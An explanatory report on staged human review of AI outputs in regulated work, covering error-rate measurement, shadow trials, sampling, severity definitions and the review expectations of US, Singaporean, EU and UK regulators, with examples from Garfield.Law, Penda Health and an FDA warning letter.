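# Human review of AI outputs before full deployment in regulated work

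## What review before deployment is for

Organisations in regulated fields such as law, medicine and banking often have experts check an AI system's work for a time before letting it run with less supervision. Garfield.Law, an English law firm whose software drafts letters and court claims for businesses chasing unpaid debts, started this way in 2025. In Legal IT Insider's *UK regulator gives green light to tech-only law firm Garfield.Law*, its founder, solicitor Philip Young, said he was checking every document before it went out and would move over time to "a risk-based sampling approach".

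A common plan across regulated work is to check AI outputs closely for a period, then decide how much checking to keep. The quality of that decision depends on what the checking reveals, and close checking can protect the public well while revealing little.

### The basic terms

An output is one thing the AI system produces that someone can judge on its own, such as a drafted letter, a summary or an approval. At Garfield.Law, a letter demanding payment is one output, and the claim form that may follow is another.

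The error rate is the share of outputs, in a stated population of cases, that contain an error of a stated severity. The definition includes severity because a misspelt street name and a demand for the wrong sum are both errors in a letter, and a rate that counts them together is of little use. The population matters just as much. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide to trying out new software on a small part of a service's traffic, gives the example of a faulty version that fails on 20% of the requests it handles. If that version receives 5% of the traffic, it adds only one percentage point to the error rate of the whole service, and the failures are barely visible on a chart of all traffic. Both figures are correct, but only the 20% shows how often the service would fail if the new version handled every request.

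One way to check a system's outputs is a silent trial, also called shadow mode, in which the system runs on live cases and the organisation records its outputs without showing them to staff or acting on them. *STEP* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, adds that the system is frozen, meaning nobody alters it during the trial. The paper cites a review that found 75 such trials of medical AI in 16 countries.

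In pre-release review, an expert checks every output before it takes effect, as Young did. In retrospective review, outputs take effect at once and an expert checks every one afterwards. In sampled review, experts check only some outputs. They may choose these at random or pick the cases where a mistake would do the most damage, which is what Young meant by "risk-based".

### Filter and measurement

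Review before deployment has two purposes. It stops bad outputs from reaching people, and it estimates how often the system is wrong, which an organisation needs to know before it reduces checking. An expert reviewing a set of outputs can serve one purpose well and the other badly.

Suppose a model drafts 1,000 letters and 50 of them (5%) contain a serious error, one that would cause material harm or break the law if someone acted on it. A cautious reviewer sends back the 200 letters that look at all doubtful, including 48 of the 50 with serious errors. Only two bad letters go out, so the review is an excellent filter. But if the organisation treats the share of letters sent back as the error rate, it will estimate 20%, four times the true rate.

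Now suppose all 1,000 letters go out unread, and a panel later draws 200 at random and checks each against the case file. If the panel judges well, it will find about ten bad letters and estimate the error rate at about 5%. This review measures the error rate well but filters nothing out, because all 50 bad letters have already reached someone.

A silent trial measures a tool's outputs without letting any take effect, so no one needs to filter them. Penda Health, a primary-care provider in Kenya, used one when it introduced AI Consult, a language-model tool that warns clinicians about possible mistakes during a visit. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), the tool ran in the background for a comparison group of clinicians, who saw none of its alerts. Penda could then count the alerts that would have appeared and compare this group on the same basis with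 the clinicians who did see alerts. This gave Penda a baseline it could not have had otherwise, but the tool did not protect the comparison group's patients.

Organisations that review AI outputs before release often have to decide what it means when the reviewer changes very little. *Future of law* (Thomas, 2026), an article for the International Bar Association, reports that a year after Garfield.Law's launch, a lawyer still checked the documents that language models had drafted but seldom adjusted one. Young thought the human check was close to becoming "more a risk factor than a benefit".

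Few corrections can mean few errors, or few errors noticed. If a reviewer never changes a correct document, then

correction rate = error rate × catch rate,

where the catch rate is the share of real errors that the reviewer notices. A correction rate of 1% fits a model that is wrong 1% of the time and a reviewer who notices everything. It fits equally well a model that is wrong 4% of the time and a reviewer who notices one error in four. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when one's own judgement or the evidence should have overruled it, makes the less comfortable reading a live possibility.

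*你的钱，可以讨回来了* (中国新闻周刊 [China Newsweek], 2026) reports that Garfield.Law had handled about 700 claims by August 2026, and that Young still reviewed every document himself, sometimes within seconds. Only one claim had gone to trial. Dominic Li, the lawyer who argued it, found the papers more professional than he had expected, but the software had miscalculated the interest due and Li had to ask for a correction. It is not clear whether Young had approved that figure. One mistake in one case cannot establish an error rate, but it took a second reader to find it. Without a second reader, a firm whose reviewer finds no errors has no good way to tell whether the model is reliable or the reviewer is missing them.

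Young could still be right. Review can do net harm when the model rarely errs and the reviewer sometimes spoils good work. If five of 1,000 documents contain an error, a reviewer who fixes four of them but introduces a mistake into ten sound documents leaves eleven faulty ones. Whether review at Garfield.Law is close to doing net harm depends on the model's error rate, the share of errors the reviewer catches and how often the reviewer damages sound work, none of which can be determined from the number of corrections alone.

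### Where the practice comes from

Staged review is much older than language models. Under US drug rules, human testing of a new drug generally runs through three phases in sequence, beginning with closely monitored first use (eCFR, *Phases of an investigation*). The last phase follows early evidence of effectiveness and usually includes several hundred to several thousand people (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011).

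Banks have a similar practice, called model validation, which their regulators expect. Staff who did not build a credit or pricing model test it before the bank relies on it.

Acceptance sampling comes from manufacturing. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, from the statistics handbook of the US standards institute NIST, traces the method's early use to the American military's testing of bullets in the Second World War. Testing used up the bullets, so inspectors could not test them all, but shipping them untested risked failures in battle. Inspectors therefore tested a random few from each lot and accepted or rejected the whole lot based on the result.

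Software companies release updates gradually. Google defines canarying as a "partial and time-limited deployment" of a change and an evaluation that helps engineers decide whether to continue the rollout.

The principle behind most plans for reducing review comes from sampling inspection. Harold Dodge, one of the two people who popularised the method, wrote in 1942 that inspection should increase with the importance of the feature inspected and decrease as inspections show good quality. For an AI system, this means checking more where mistakes would do more harm and checking less as the record improves.

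NIST stresses, however, that the main purpose of acceptance sampling is to decide whether a lot, or batch, is likely to be acceptable, "not to estimate the quality of the lot". An organisation that passes a month of AI outputs this way has only decided to accept that month's outputs. To predict next year's error rate, it needs an estimate from a sample that is large and typical enough to support one.

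The software tradition carries over less completely. A failed web request returns an error code almost at once, so a program can compare the new version with the old one and withdraw it automatically. But somebody qualified has to read a letter to find that it misstates the interest on a debt. Expert time therefore becomes the main constraint in regulated work, while a software release needs little or none of it.

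Recent proposals for AI combine these traditions. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026), a roadmap for medical AI, begins with tests of each component, followed by a silent deployment, a live evaluation in which clinicians keep authority over decisions, and monitoring after launch. A successful silent deployment does not by itself justify switching the system on. Each step needs acceptance criteria fixed in advance, named owners, and a rollback procedure. The paper proposes this sequence without reporting results from it, but governments have begun to try similar ones, as Utah has in its pilot of AI prescription renewals.

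### Why regulated work relies on it

Many outputs in regulated work have legal effect. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association and its international arm (AAA-ICDR, 2025) opened an "AI arbitrator" to two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. The parties first confirm that the system has summarised their submissions accurately. The system then drafts a proposed award with citations to the record. AAA says a trained human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it as needed and issues it. The award binds the parties, and courts will set it aside only on narrow grounds. An error found a month later may be impossible to correct, so review has to catch it before the award is issued.

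A licensed person is also accountable for the outputs. When the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised Garfield.Law, it stated that named solicitors would be responsible for all the system's outputs and for anything that went wrong. It also sought reassurance that the firm had processes to check the quality of its work, and noted that claims would get greater oversight in the launch phase so that problems could be identified. A solicitor therefore has good reason to read everything at first and to want a defensible number before reading less, because they remain responsible for the outputs they don't read.

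*Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues, 2026) argues that no institution should approve a language-model system for live use on benchmark performance alone. Benchmarks are standard sets of questions on which developers compare models. They are easy to consult and already exist for law, medicine and finance, so a firm might rely on published results instead of reviewing outputs before deployment. The paper comes from Prometeia, a company that validates AI applications for financial institutions.

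Payzun and colleagues call benchmarks "sampling instruments", which show how a model performs on known families of tasks. A bank's own documents, products, local terminology and rules may be quite different. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a model gets 2% of simple questions wrong and 25% of questions that require it to combine several documents. Its error rate is about 3% on a benchmark where 5% of the questions are of the harder kind, but the same model has an error rate of about 9% in a bank where 30% are. Averages can also hide rare but severe failures, so Payzun and colleagues want reports to show results by category and the worst cases found.

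The other argument for review before deployment is that benchmarks test a model rather than the whole system a firm deploys. A typical financial application splits documents into pieces, searches them for relevant passages, builds a prompt, generates an answer, and decides whether to pass the case to a person. If the search step fetches last year's product terms, even a very strong model can produce a fluent but wrong answer. This reason for review therefore remains as models improve.

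*Benchmarks Are Not Validation* is a position paper based on its authors' experience, and it does not measure how often systems with good benchmark scores fail in use. Penda's rollout provides at least one example from another field. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* reports that observers who sat with clinicians found slow computer systems delaying AI Consult's feedback. This problem had not appeared in testing before deployment, and no set of medical exam questions would have revealed it.

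Payzun and colleagues would keep benchmarks for comparing models and for initial screening. They also recommend that a firm write its own test set, but acknowledge that this can be difficult. Past data may be scarce, experts' time for labelling is expensive, invented cases can introduce bias, and the firm may not yet have decided what behaviour is acceptable. These problems are greatest for new systems, which have little history of live use or known failures to learn from. For workflows where errors would have a high impact, they therefore recommend shadow mode, limited releases and human review before full deployment.

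Evidence from live review can also go out of date. A newer model may score higher on a benchmark but refuse different requests, cite sources differently or use its tools less reliably. Payzun and colleagues therefore recommend that firms retest after every model change, using known failures and high-risk cases. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, points out that a supplier's update can alter a product's behaviour with no visible change to the product's own code. A firm that rents its model needs to know when the supplier replaces it, because the firm's pilot results may not apply to the new model.

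## What regulators expect before first use

Regulators in banking, data protection and medicines expect organisations to test an AI system and assign competent people to oversee it before relying on it. Some of these expectations are set in law, and breaking the law can bring fines or court orders. Others are guidance on how the regulator thinks firms should meet broader duties, such as a bank's duty to operate safely and soundly, and a firm that departs from guidance has not necessarily broken any law. Either way, the firm usually decides how many outputs to check and how many errors to accept.

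### Banks in the United States

US bank regulators set expectations for models long before banks had generative AI. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on managing the risks of statistical and financial models. Bankers called it SR 11-7, after its Federal Reserve number. A third regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). An opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, traces SR 11-7 to the 2008 financial crisis. Banks had relied on models that underestimated how closely losses would move together in a crisis, and too few independent people had challenged them.

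On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into numerical estimates. This definition covers a program that estimates each loan applicant's risk of default, but not a spreadsheet that adds up the applicant's debts.

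Validation assesses whether a model performs as expected, how reliable it is and what its limits are. The agencies say it "generally occurs prior to a model's first use". It includes examining the model's design, including the assumptions, the choice of data and the developers' tests. It also includes outcomes analysis, which compares the model's outputs with real outcomes. For the loan model, a bank could compare the defaults the model predicts for past applicants with the defaults that occurred, and check whether the gap is within the limits the bank has set. After launch, the bank keeps monitoring the model in case new products, clients or market conditions make it less accurate.

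Outcomes analysis is harder for a system that drafts text. A lender can check a default prediction against whether the loan defaulted, but no later event shows whether a letter to a customer was correct, so experts have to judge it.

The agencies accept that a bank may sometimes have to use a model before validation is complete, for example to meet an urgent business need. The bank should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, explain them to the people concerned, and choose suitable controls, such as limits on the model's use or closer monitoring. A bank facing a sudden wave of fraud, for instance, could use a new detection model at once, but only on one type of payment and only to flag payments for staff, not to block them. This is close to a pilot with human review. However, the agencies give no deadline for completing the validation, so a bank has to set its own to keep the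 exception from becoming permanent.

The agencies also expect "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts throughout a model's life. These experts need enough knowledge to find faults, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made. A junior analyst who finds a serious flaw but has no way to delay the launch does not provide effective challenge. The agencies warn of conflicts of interest between the people who develop a model and those who validate it. Expert review of AI outputs carries the same risk, because a reviewer whose bonus depends on the launch date has a reason to find few errors.

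How rigorous all this should be depends on a model's materiality, which combines its purpose with how much of the bank's business relies on its output. The agencies expect a bank that buys a model from a vendor to validate it or have an outside party do so, even if the bank never sees the vendor's code or data.

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes two kinds of system that many banks are now piloting: generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions on its own to carry out tasks. The stated reason is that both are "novel and rapidly evolving". SR 26-2 can therefore cover a bank's fraud-scoring model but not the language model that drafts a report on the suspicious payment. The footnote leaves banks to choose controls for these tools based on their own risk management practices.

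SR 26-2 is not binding, even for the models it covers. The agencies state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", but they can still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. Skipping validation therefore does not by itself break a rule, but a bank could still face action if the untested model put it at risk.

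How much pressure remains in practice is debatable. The piece in American Banker argues that examiners will still ask how a bank tests and challenges its generative AI. It notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found SR 11-7 to be a rule under the Congressional Review Act even though the agencies had labelled it guidance. That precedent is limited because the finding concerned SR 11-7, whereas SR 26-2 expressly rules out criticism for non-compliance alone. Examiners' power over unsafe practices supports the argument better, since it gives them grounds to ask about any system, including one that SR 26-2 leaves out.

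The OCC said in April that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" that would cover banks' use of generative and agentic AI. The request would gather comments and impose no duties, so any new expectations would have to come later. The US Treasury has released a lexicon of AI terms and an AI risk management framework for financial firms. Krieg DeVault's *U.S. Treasury Releases AI Risk Management Tools for Financial Institutions* describes both as resources to help firms adopt AI more securely and consistently.

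### Financial firms in Singapore

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, chose a much wider scope. Its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management, issued on October 7, 2026, apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026). Digital Policy Alert, which tracks new regulation, confirms that this includes generative AI and AI agents. The guidelines therefore cover a language model that drafts letters for a small insurer in Singapore, although SR 26-2 would not cover the same model even at the largest US bank.

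According to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) mainly expects firms to strengthen oversight of AI risks with clear accountability, manage those risks throughout a system's life, manage the risks of third-party AI, and do all of this in proportion to the risk. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) adds that a firm is accountable for the AI in the services it delivers even when another company develops or operates it. A bank that uses a vendor's language model therefore cannot rely on the vendor's tests alone.

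The consultation draft of November 2025 set out in more detail how testing should depend on risk. As Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice* explains, a firm would list its uses of AI, assess the materiality of each, and test each in proportion. Materiality would depend on the use's impact, complexity and reliance. Impact means what a failure could do to the firm, its customers and others. Reliance depends on how much autonomy the system has and how much human oversight there is in the process it supports.

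Because MAS includes reliance in materiality, a firm that reduces human review may be expected to do more testing. Suppose an insurer's model drafts claim decisions and a person approves each one. If the insurer later lets the model decide small claims alone, reliance goes up even though the model and the claims are the same, so materiality may go up too. The US guidance does not list the degree of human oversight as a separate factor in materiality.

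Under the draft, firms should also give the people who oversee AI the necessary capabilities and authority, and design systems that people can oversee. They should document a system's development well enough for an independent reviewer or auditor to understand it and potentially replicate the system's results.

According to Digital Policy Alert, firms have until October 7, 2027 to meet the requirements on oversight and risk management systems, and until October 7, 2028 to meet those on life cycle controls and capability. The draft included testing and human oversight in the life cycle controls, so most of the requirements on expert review probably fall under the later date.

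The guidelines set out supervisory expectations and are not law. Hogan Lovells called the draft and its accompanying industry handbook "concrete, albeit non-binding", but thought they made MAS more likely to examine AI governance in routine inspections. Linklaters, in *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions*, found the draft less prescriptive than the EU's AI Act but expected it to require major compliance work. A Singaporean bank therefore has more reason than an American one to expect questions about how it tested a language model, although neither would break a law merely by departing from the guidance.

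MAS has been more cautious about agents. Tan reports that MAS will consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance about agents would be useful. Shortly before it issued the guidelines, MAS was asked whether it would make a framework called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime mandatory. According to Fintech News Singapore, it made no commitment. The framework covers how a firm authorises an agent's actions, when human oversight begins and what the firm records.

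International work is at an earlier stage. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, has published a consultation report with 12 sound practices for AI in finance. Six deal with risks during development and deployment, according to RegTech Analyst's *FSB sets AI guidelines for global financial institutions*.

### The EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, firms that breach the main duties for high-risk systems face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for small firms. High-risk uses include credit scoring, recruitment, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. The Act divides the duties between providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, who use it in their work. A bank that builds and uses its own credit-scoring system is both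 a provider and a deployer.

Article 9 requires providers to test a high-risk system before they sell it or put it into service, using "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. This comes close to requiring an acceptance threshold, which is the highest error rate at which an organisation will move to the next stage, set before it sees the data. The Act leaves the choice of metric and threshold to the provider.

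Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its outputs, disregard or reverse them, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. When a system identifies a person remotely from biometric data such as a face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

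Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

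Neither article requires a person to check every output before it takes effect. A deployer could comply by reviewing outputs before release, or by having a trained person who monitors the system and can intervene, if that gives effective oversight of the particular use. Other laws may require more. For example, EU data protection law restricts firms from making significant decisions about people by automated means alone.

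Article 60 covers pilots in which a provider tests a high-risk system in real conditions before putting it on the market. It applies to tests outside regulatory sandboxes, which are schemes for testing a system under a regulator's supervision. The provider must submit a test plan to the national authority and obtain approval. A test can last up to six months, with one extension of up to six more. Participants must give informed consent, except in some law enforcement tests where asking for it would make the test impossible.

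The provider must also make sure that people can effectively reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. A silent trial meets this condition easily because nobody acts on the outputs. A pilot with retrospective review is possible only where the firm can undo the effects, and changing the record is not always enough. A bank can reopen a loan application that the system wrongly refused, but the applicant may have lost the house by then.

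Most of the Act's high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates: December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. The postponement concerns Articles 9, 14 and 26, while the Commission's proposal kept the original date for Article 60. A bank that pilots a credit-scoring system now may well still be relying on the results when the postponed duties begin to apply.

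### Data protection in the United Kingdom

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, is unusually specific about what to write down. Its *Human review* says an organisation should have a test plan that sets out the criteria, sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance. The plan should also describe the checks that keep the error rate within that tolerance. The organisation should report the results to senior management.

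The ICO says reviewers should have suitable qualifications and training, a manageable caseload, and enough independence and influence to affect senior decisions. The organisation should log each case in which a reviewer overrides the system, with the reasons. If it outsources the reviews, it should check that they take place at the right stages and follow the organisation's directions.

These expectations matter legally because UK law gives people extra protections when an organisation makes a significant decision about them by solely automated means. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement. The ICO warns that human review can become meaningless when reviewers are subject to automation bias or cannot interpret the system's outputs. Suppose a loan officer confirms 300 automated refusals in an hour without opening the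 files. Although a person approved each refusal, the bank may still have made 300 solely automated decisions. If so, it will need the required safeguards, such as a way for applicants to contest the result.

The log of overrides can help to show whether review is meaningful, but a low number of overrides is ambiguous, as is a low number of corrections at Garfield.Law. The ICO suggests that organisations consider "mystery shopping" exercises, in which they deliberately supply misleading information to test more directly whether reviewers' input is meaningful. It also lists, as options to consider, returning to manual review when automated decisions fall below the accepted level and having a fallback arrangement while developers fix a fault.

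The ICO also treats reviewers as a possible source of errors. A bad correction can affect future decisions if the organisation feeds reviewers' decisions back into the system. Organisations should therefore test the review process on a sample of decisions, and have a way to re-review or overturn decisions if, for example, one reviewer proves unreliable.

The guidance is not law, but it concerns duties under UK data protection law, which the ICO enforces. An organisation may find another way to comply. But without a record of how it chose its sample or what tolerance it accepted, it will have trouble showing that its review was more than a formality.

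### Medicines manufacturing in the United States

Rules for making medicines are stricter about who must review a document. US regulations require drug manufacturers to have a quality control unit, and 21 CFR 211.22(c) makes this unit responsible for approving or rejecting all procedures and specifications that affect a drug's identity, strength, quality and purity. This applies whether an employee, a consultant or an AI system wrote the draft.

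In 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applied this rule to a manufacturer that had used generative AI to write drug specifications, operating procedures, and production and control records. Exponent (2026), a consultancy, describes the resulting warning letter as the first of its kind. The FDA found that the firm had not reviewed the documents thoroughly and had distributed drugs without process validation, which shows that a manufacturing process reliably yields a product that meets its specification. The firm told investigators it had not known that validation was legally required because its AI agent had never mentioned it.

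The missing validation shows a weakness in reviewing outputs one at a time. A reviewer could have read every document the agent wrote, found each one accurate, and still not noticed that a whole step was missing. Exponent notes that omissions are harder to find than invented content. To catch them, a reviewer must compare the complete set of documents with an independent list of what the law requires.

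Distributing drugs without process validation would have been a violation even if people had written every document, so the letter did not create a new duty for AI. According to Exponent, the FDA did not discourage generative AI altogether, but stated that firms must validate any AI-based systems they use, including those in manufacturing and quality control. A warning letter notifies a firm of violations and gives it a chance to correct them. It is not itself a penalty, but the FDA can seize products or seek a court order if the firm doesn't correct the violations.

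The quality control unit in this field must approve or reject *all* the procedures and specifications concerned, so a manufacturer could not move to sampled review of them even after a thousand documents without an error. A firm should find out whether the law allows less review before planning a pilot meant to lead to it.

### What the rules leave open

None of these rules sets a general maximum error rate or a minimum number of outputs to check. The US agencies refer to the bank's own "established performance thresholds", the EU leaves thresholds to the provider, and the ICO wants the organisation to document a tolerance but doesn't specify one. Regulators can be more specific when they deal with a single firm, as Utah was in its waiver for AI prescription renewals.

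Regulators have good reason not to set a single acceptable error rate for all uses, since it would be too strict for some and too lax for others. An error rate of 1% might be acceptable in summaries of internal meetings but intolerable in drug doses. The drawback is that a firm can document a generous tolerance, meet it, and have its paperwork in order. A supervisor who objects must then argue that the tolerance was unreasonable without an official figure to cite.

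The rules also do not specify how sample size should relate to tolerance. Suppose a firm sets a tolerance of 3%, checks 100 outputs chosen at random and finds two errors. The measured error rate is 2%, so the system passes. But a system that is wrong 6% of the time would produce two errors or fewer in about one such sample in twenty, so this result does not rule out an error rate twice the tolerance. The firm could document all of this as the ICO asks and still have too little evidence for its decision.

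Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act are mostly about using human review to catch bad outputs, so a firm can comply with them and still not know its error rate. Outcomes analysis and the ICO's test plan are about measurement, but neither specifies how low an error rate must be before a firm may reduce review.

The US agencies refer to "material errors" and the ICO to the "rate of error", but neither explains what would count as an error in a drafted letter or a claim decision, so the firm has to define it.

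## Deciding what counts as an error and how few are acceptable

A hypothetical insurer uses a model to draft 40,000 claim decisions a year. Each draft contains a decision to pay or refuse, an amount and a letter to the claimant. People make these decisions now and make a serious error in about 1% of cases, or 400 a year. The insurer has set an acceptance threshold of 0.5%, so it will reduce human review only if it has good evidence that the model would make serious errors in no more than 200 decisions a year.

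These figures mean little until the insurer has defined a serious error. If it waits for the results, people who want the launch will have a reason to argue for whichever definition lets the model pass. The insurer should make five decisions in writing before anyone reviews an output.

| Decision | The insurer's rule |
|---|---|
| Unit judged | One drafted claim decision, including its letter. A reopened claim counts as a new decision. |
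| Population | Every motor, home and travel claim that arrives during the pilot, including any for which the model produces no draft. |
| Error types | Wrongful approval, wrongful refusal, wrong amount, false statement, omission. |
| Severity | Serious if the draft refuses a valid claim, pays an invalid one, gets a payment wrong by more than $500 or breaks the law on handling claims. Otherwise minor. |
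| Changes | Only the head of audit, who has no stake in the launch date, may change a definition, and must record the date and the reason. |

Few firms will find a ready-made standard that covers all this. *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI* (2026), a review of 46 frameworks for medical AI, found that only 11.4% were rigorous and included validation aligned with the system's intended use.

### The unit and the population

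The same outputs can look safe or dangerous depending on whether errors are counted per sentence or per note. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), doctors checked 450 notes that a language model had written from transcripts of medical consultations. They found hallucinations, meaning information with no support in the transcript, in 191 of 12,999 sentences, or 1.47%. But they classed 84 of the hallucinations and 286 omissions as major, for a total of 370 major errors, or about 0.8 per note.

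These totals don't show what share of notes had at least one major error, since one note can contain several. A clinic that wants to stop checking notes needs to know that share, because a doctor relies on the whole note. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Some of that spread may come from differences in what each study counted.

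Reviewers need to define the population of cases as carefully as they define an error. In NAIC's *Market Conduct Regulation Modernization* (2026), a set of industry comments to the association of US state insurance regulators, the American Council of Life Insurers notes that companies classify reopened claims and duplicate records differently, which makes their reports inconsistent. The council also gives the example of a 50% exception rate based on two claims, where only one claim was an exception.

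Excluding cases can also change the error rate. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) compared 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch hospital. Clinicians rejected nine of the model's summaries, or 3.1%, as untrustworthy. The study had left out six other cases because the model failed to generate a summary. Counting those as failures would raise the figure to 15 of 298, or 5%. Leaving them out makes sense in a study of writing quality, but a hospital that relies on the system also has to deal with the missing summaries.

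### Error types and severity

Omissions are harder to see than false statements, as the case of the drug manufacturer with no process validation shows. Zhou's definition of factual errors includes leaving out critical facts that "a competent domain expert would consider necessary" for the task.

Human claims handlers omit things too. In 2014, the Missouri Department of Insurance settled a case against Cameron Mutual, a property and casualty insurer, after examining its claims. The settlement, part of the department's *Order of the Director* (2014), lists seven findings. Each was that the company had failed to do something, such as tell customers about a type of cover or pay title fees on written-off cars. Cameron disputed some of the findings and admitted no wrongdoing.

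A detailed severity scale comes from Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, which tests AI advice on 100 cases based on questions that doctors had sent to specialists. The researchers listed 4,249 actions that a doctor might plausibly take in these cases, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9 without seeing one another's ratings:

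- A rating of 7 to 9 means that the doctor should take the action, so leaving it out is an error of omission.
- A rating of 1 to 3 means that the doctor should not take it, so recommending it is an error of commission.
- A rating of 4 to 6 means that the choice is uncertain, and neither course counts as an error.

An error's severity depends on how far its rating is from the midpoint of the scale. A rating of 3 or 7 is mild, 2 or 8 is moderate, and 1 or 9 is severe. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rate it as severe; otherwise it gets a lower grade.

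On this scale, the share of cases in which following a system's advice could cause severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, partly because the automated grader often counted an action as missing when the advice implied it without stating it. Requiring all three physicians to agree stops one harsh rater from inflating the number of severe errors, but it produces a lower figure than a majority vote would. The physicians rated medical harm, not financial harm, so an insurer could use the method but would need its own definitions of harm.

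Asgari and colleagues used a simpler scale. They classed an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected, and minor otherwise. This is easier to apply because reviewers only have to judge whether somebody would act differently. The insurer's reviewers would judge whether the claimant would get a different decision or amount.

Where reviewers set the cut-off on a severity scale matters as much as the scale itself. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) reports errors in 89 of 1,008 evaluations of models' reasoning, or 8.8%. Of the 93 errors found, ten were of high severity and none were critical. The error rate is 8.8% if every error counts, about 1% if only high-severity and critical errors count, and zero if only critical errors count.

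Definitions that seem complete may still have gaps. In *IndoNutriQA* (2026), a test of nutrition advice in Indonesian, three experts noted repeated text or stray formatting in some answers but still gave those answers high scores, because they did not regard the defects as clinical errors. The insurer could look for such gaps by trying its definitions on 50 old claims before the pilot and leaving those claims out of the results. If it changes a definition later, reviewers should judge the earlier outputs again so that the final error rate does not mix two definitions.

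### Why a single accuracy figure misleads

Suppose 4,000 of the insurer's 40,000 claims are invalid, and the model makes 200 serious errors. Its accuracy is 99.5% whichever errors it makes, but it approves one in 20 invalid claims if all 200 are wrongful approvals, and refuses one in 180 valid claims if all 200 are wrongful refusals.

Wrongly approving a claim costs the insurer money, and the insurer may never find out, since the person it paid has little reason to complain. Wrongly refusing a claim can leave somebody unable to repair their home. The insurer should therefore report the two error rates separately, and could set a lower limit for wrongful refusals.

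Combining false statements with omissions causes a similar problem. *IatroBench* (2026) separately scores the harm from what models' medical answers say and what they leave out. GPT-5.2 did better than Claude Opus on harmful content (0.09 against 0.16, where lower is better) but worse on harmful omissions (1.13 against 0.79), so which model looks safer depends on the type of error. However, an Opus model did the scoring, so the comparison is not independent.

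Averages across categories can hide where the errors are. According to *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), models planning the initial investigations for cancer patients had an omission rate of 33.4% for clinical decisions and an error rate of 0.3%. In staging, which establishes how far a cancer has spread, the rates were 3.1% for omissions and 48.2% for errors. A simple average of about 18% omissions and 24% errors describes neither phase. A hospital would need to look for missing tests when reviewing investigation plans and for wrong conclusions when reviewing staging.

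In a total score, strengths can also offset weaknesses. In the Dutch study, the model's summaries and the physicians' had the same median total, 14 out of 15. The model's were less complete but more concise, and a point for concision made up for a point lost on completeness. A doctor taking over a patient's care might not accept a less complete summary because it is more concise.

The insurer's threshold has the same weakness if it applies only to the total. Suppose 2,000 of the claims involve an injury, and the model makes serious errors in 6% of them, or 120. If it also makes serious errors in 0.2% of the other 38,000, or 76, the total is 196 and the overall rate is 0.49%. The model passes despite its 6% serious error rate on injury claims. The insurer could set a separate limit for injury claims or have people continue to handle them.

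### Three ways to set the threshold

The insurer's 0.5% limit is absolute, meaning it doesn't depend on how well people do the work. Regulators have used absolute figures to judge human work. In the Cameron examination, Missouri used the NAIC handbook's benchmark error rates of 7% for claims practices and 10% for other trade practices. Examiners presumed that a rate above the benchmark showed a general business practice rather than isolated mistakes.

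For the insurer, 7% would be 2,800 decisions a year. The benchmark is a poor guide to how many serious errors to accept, because it also covers lesser violations, and staying below it does not make the violations lawful.

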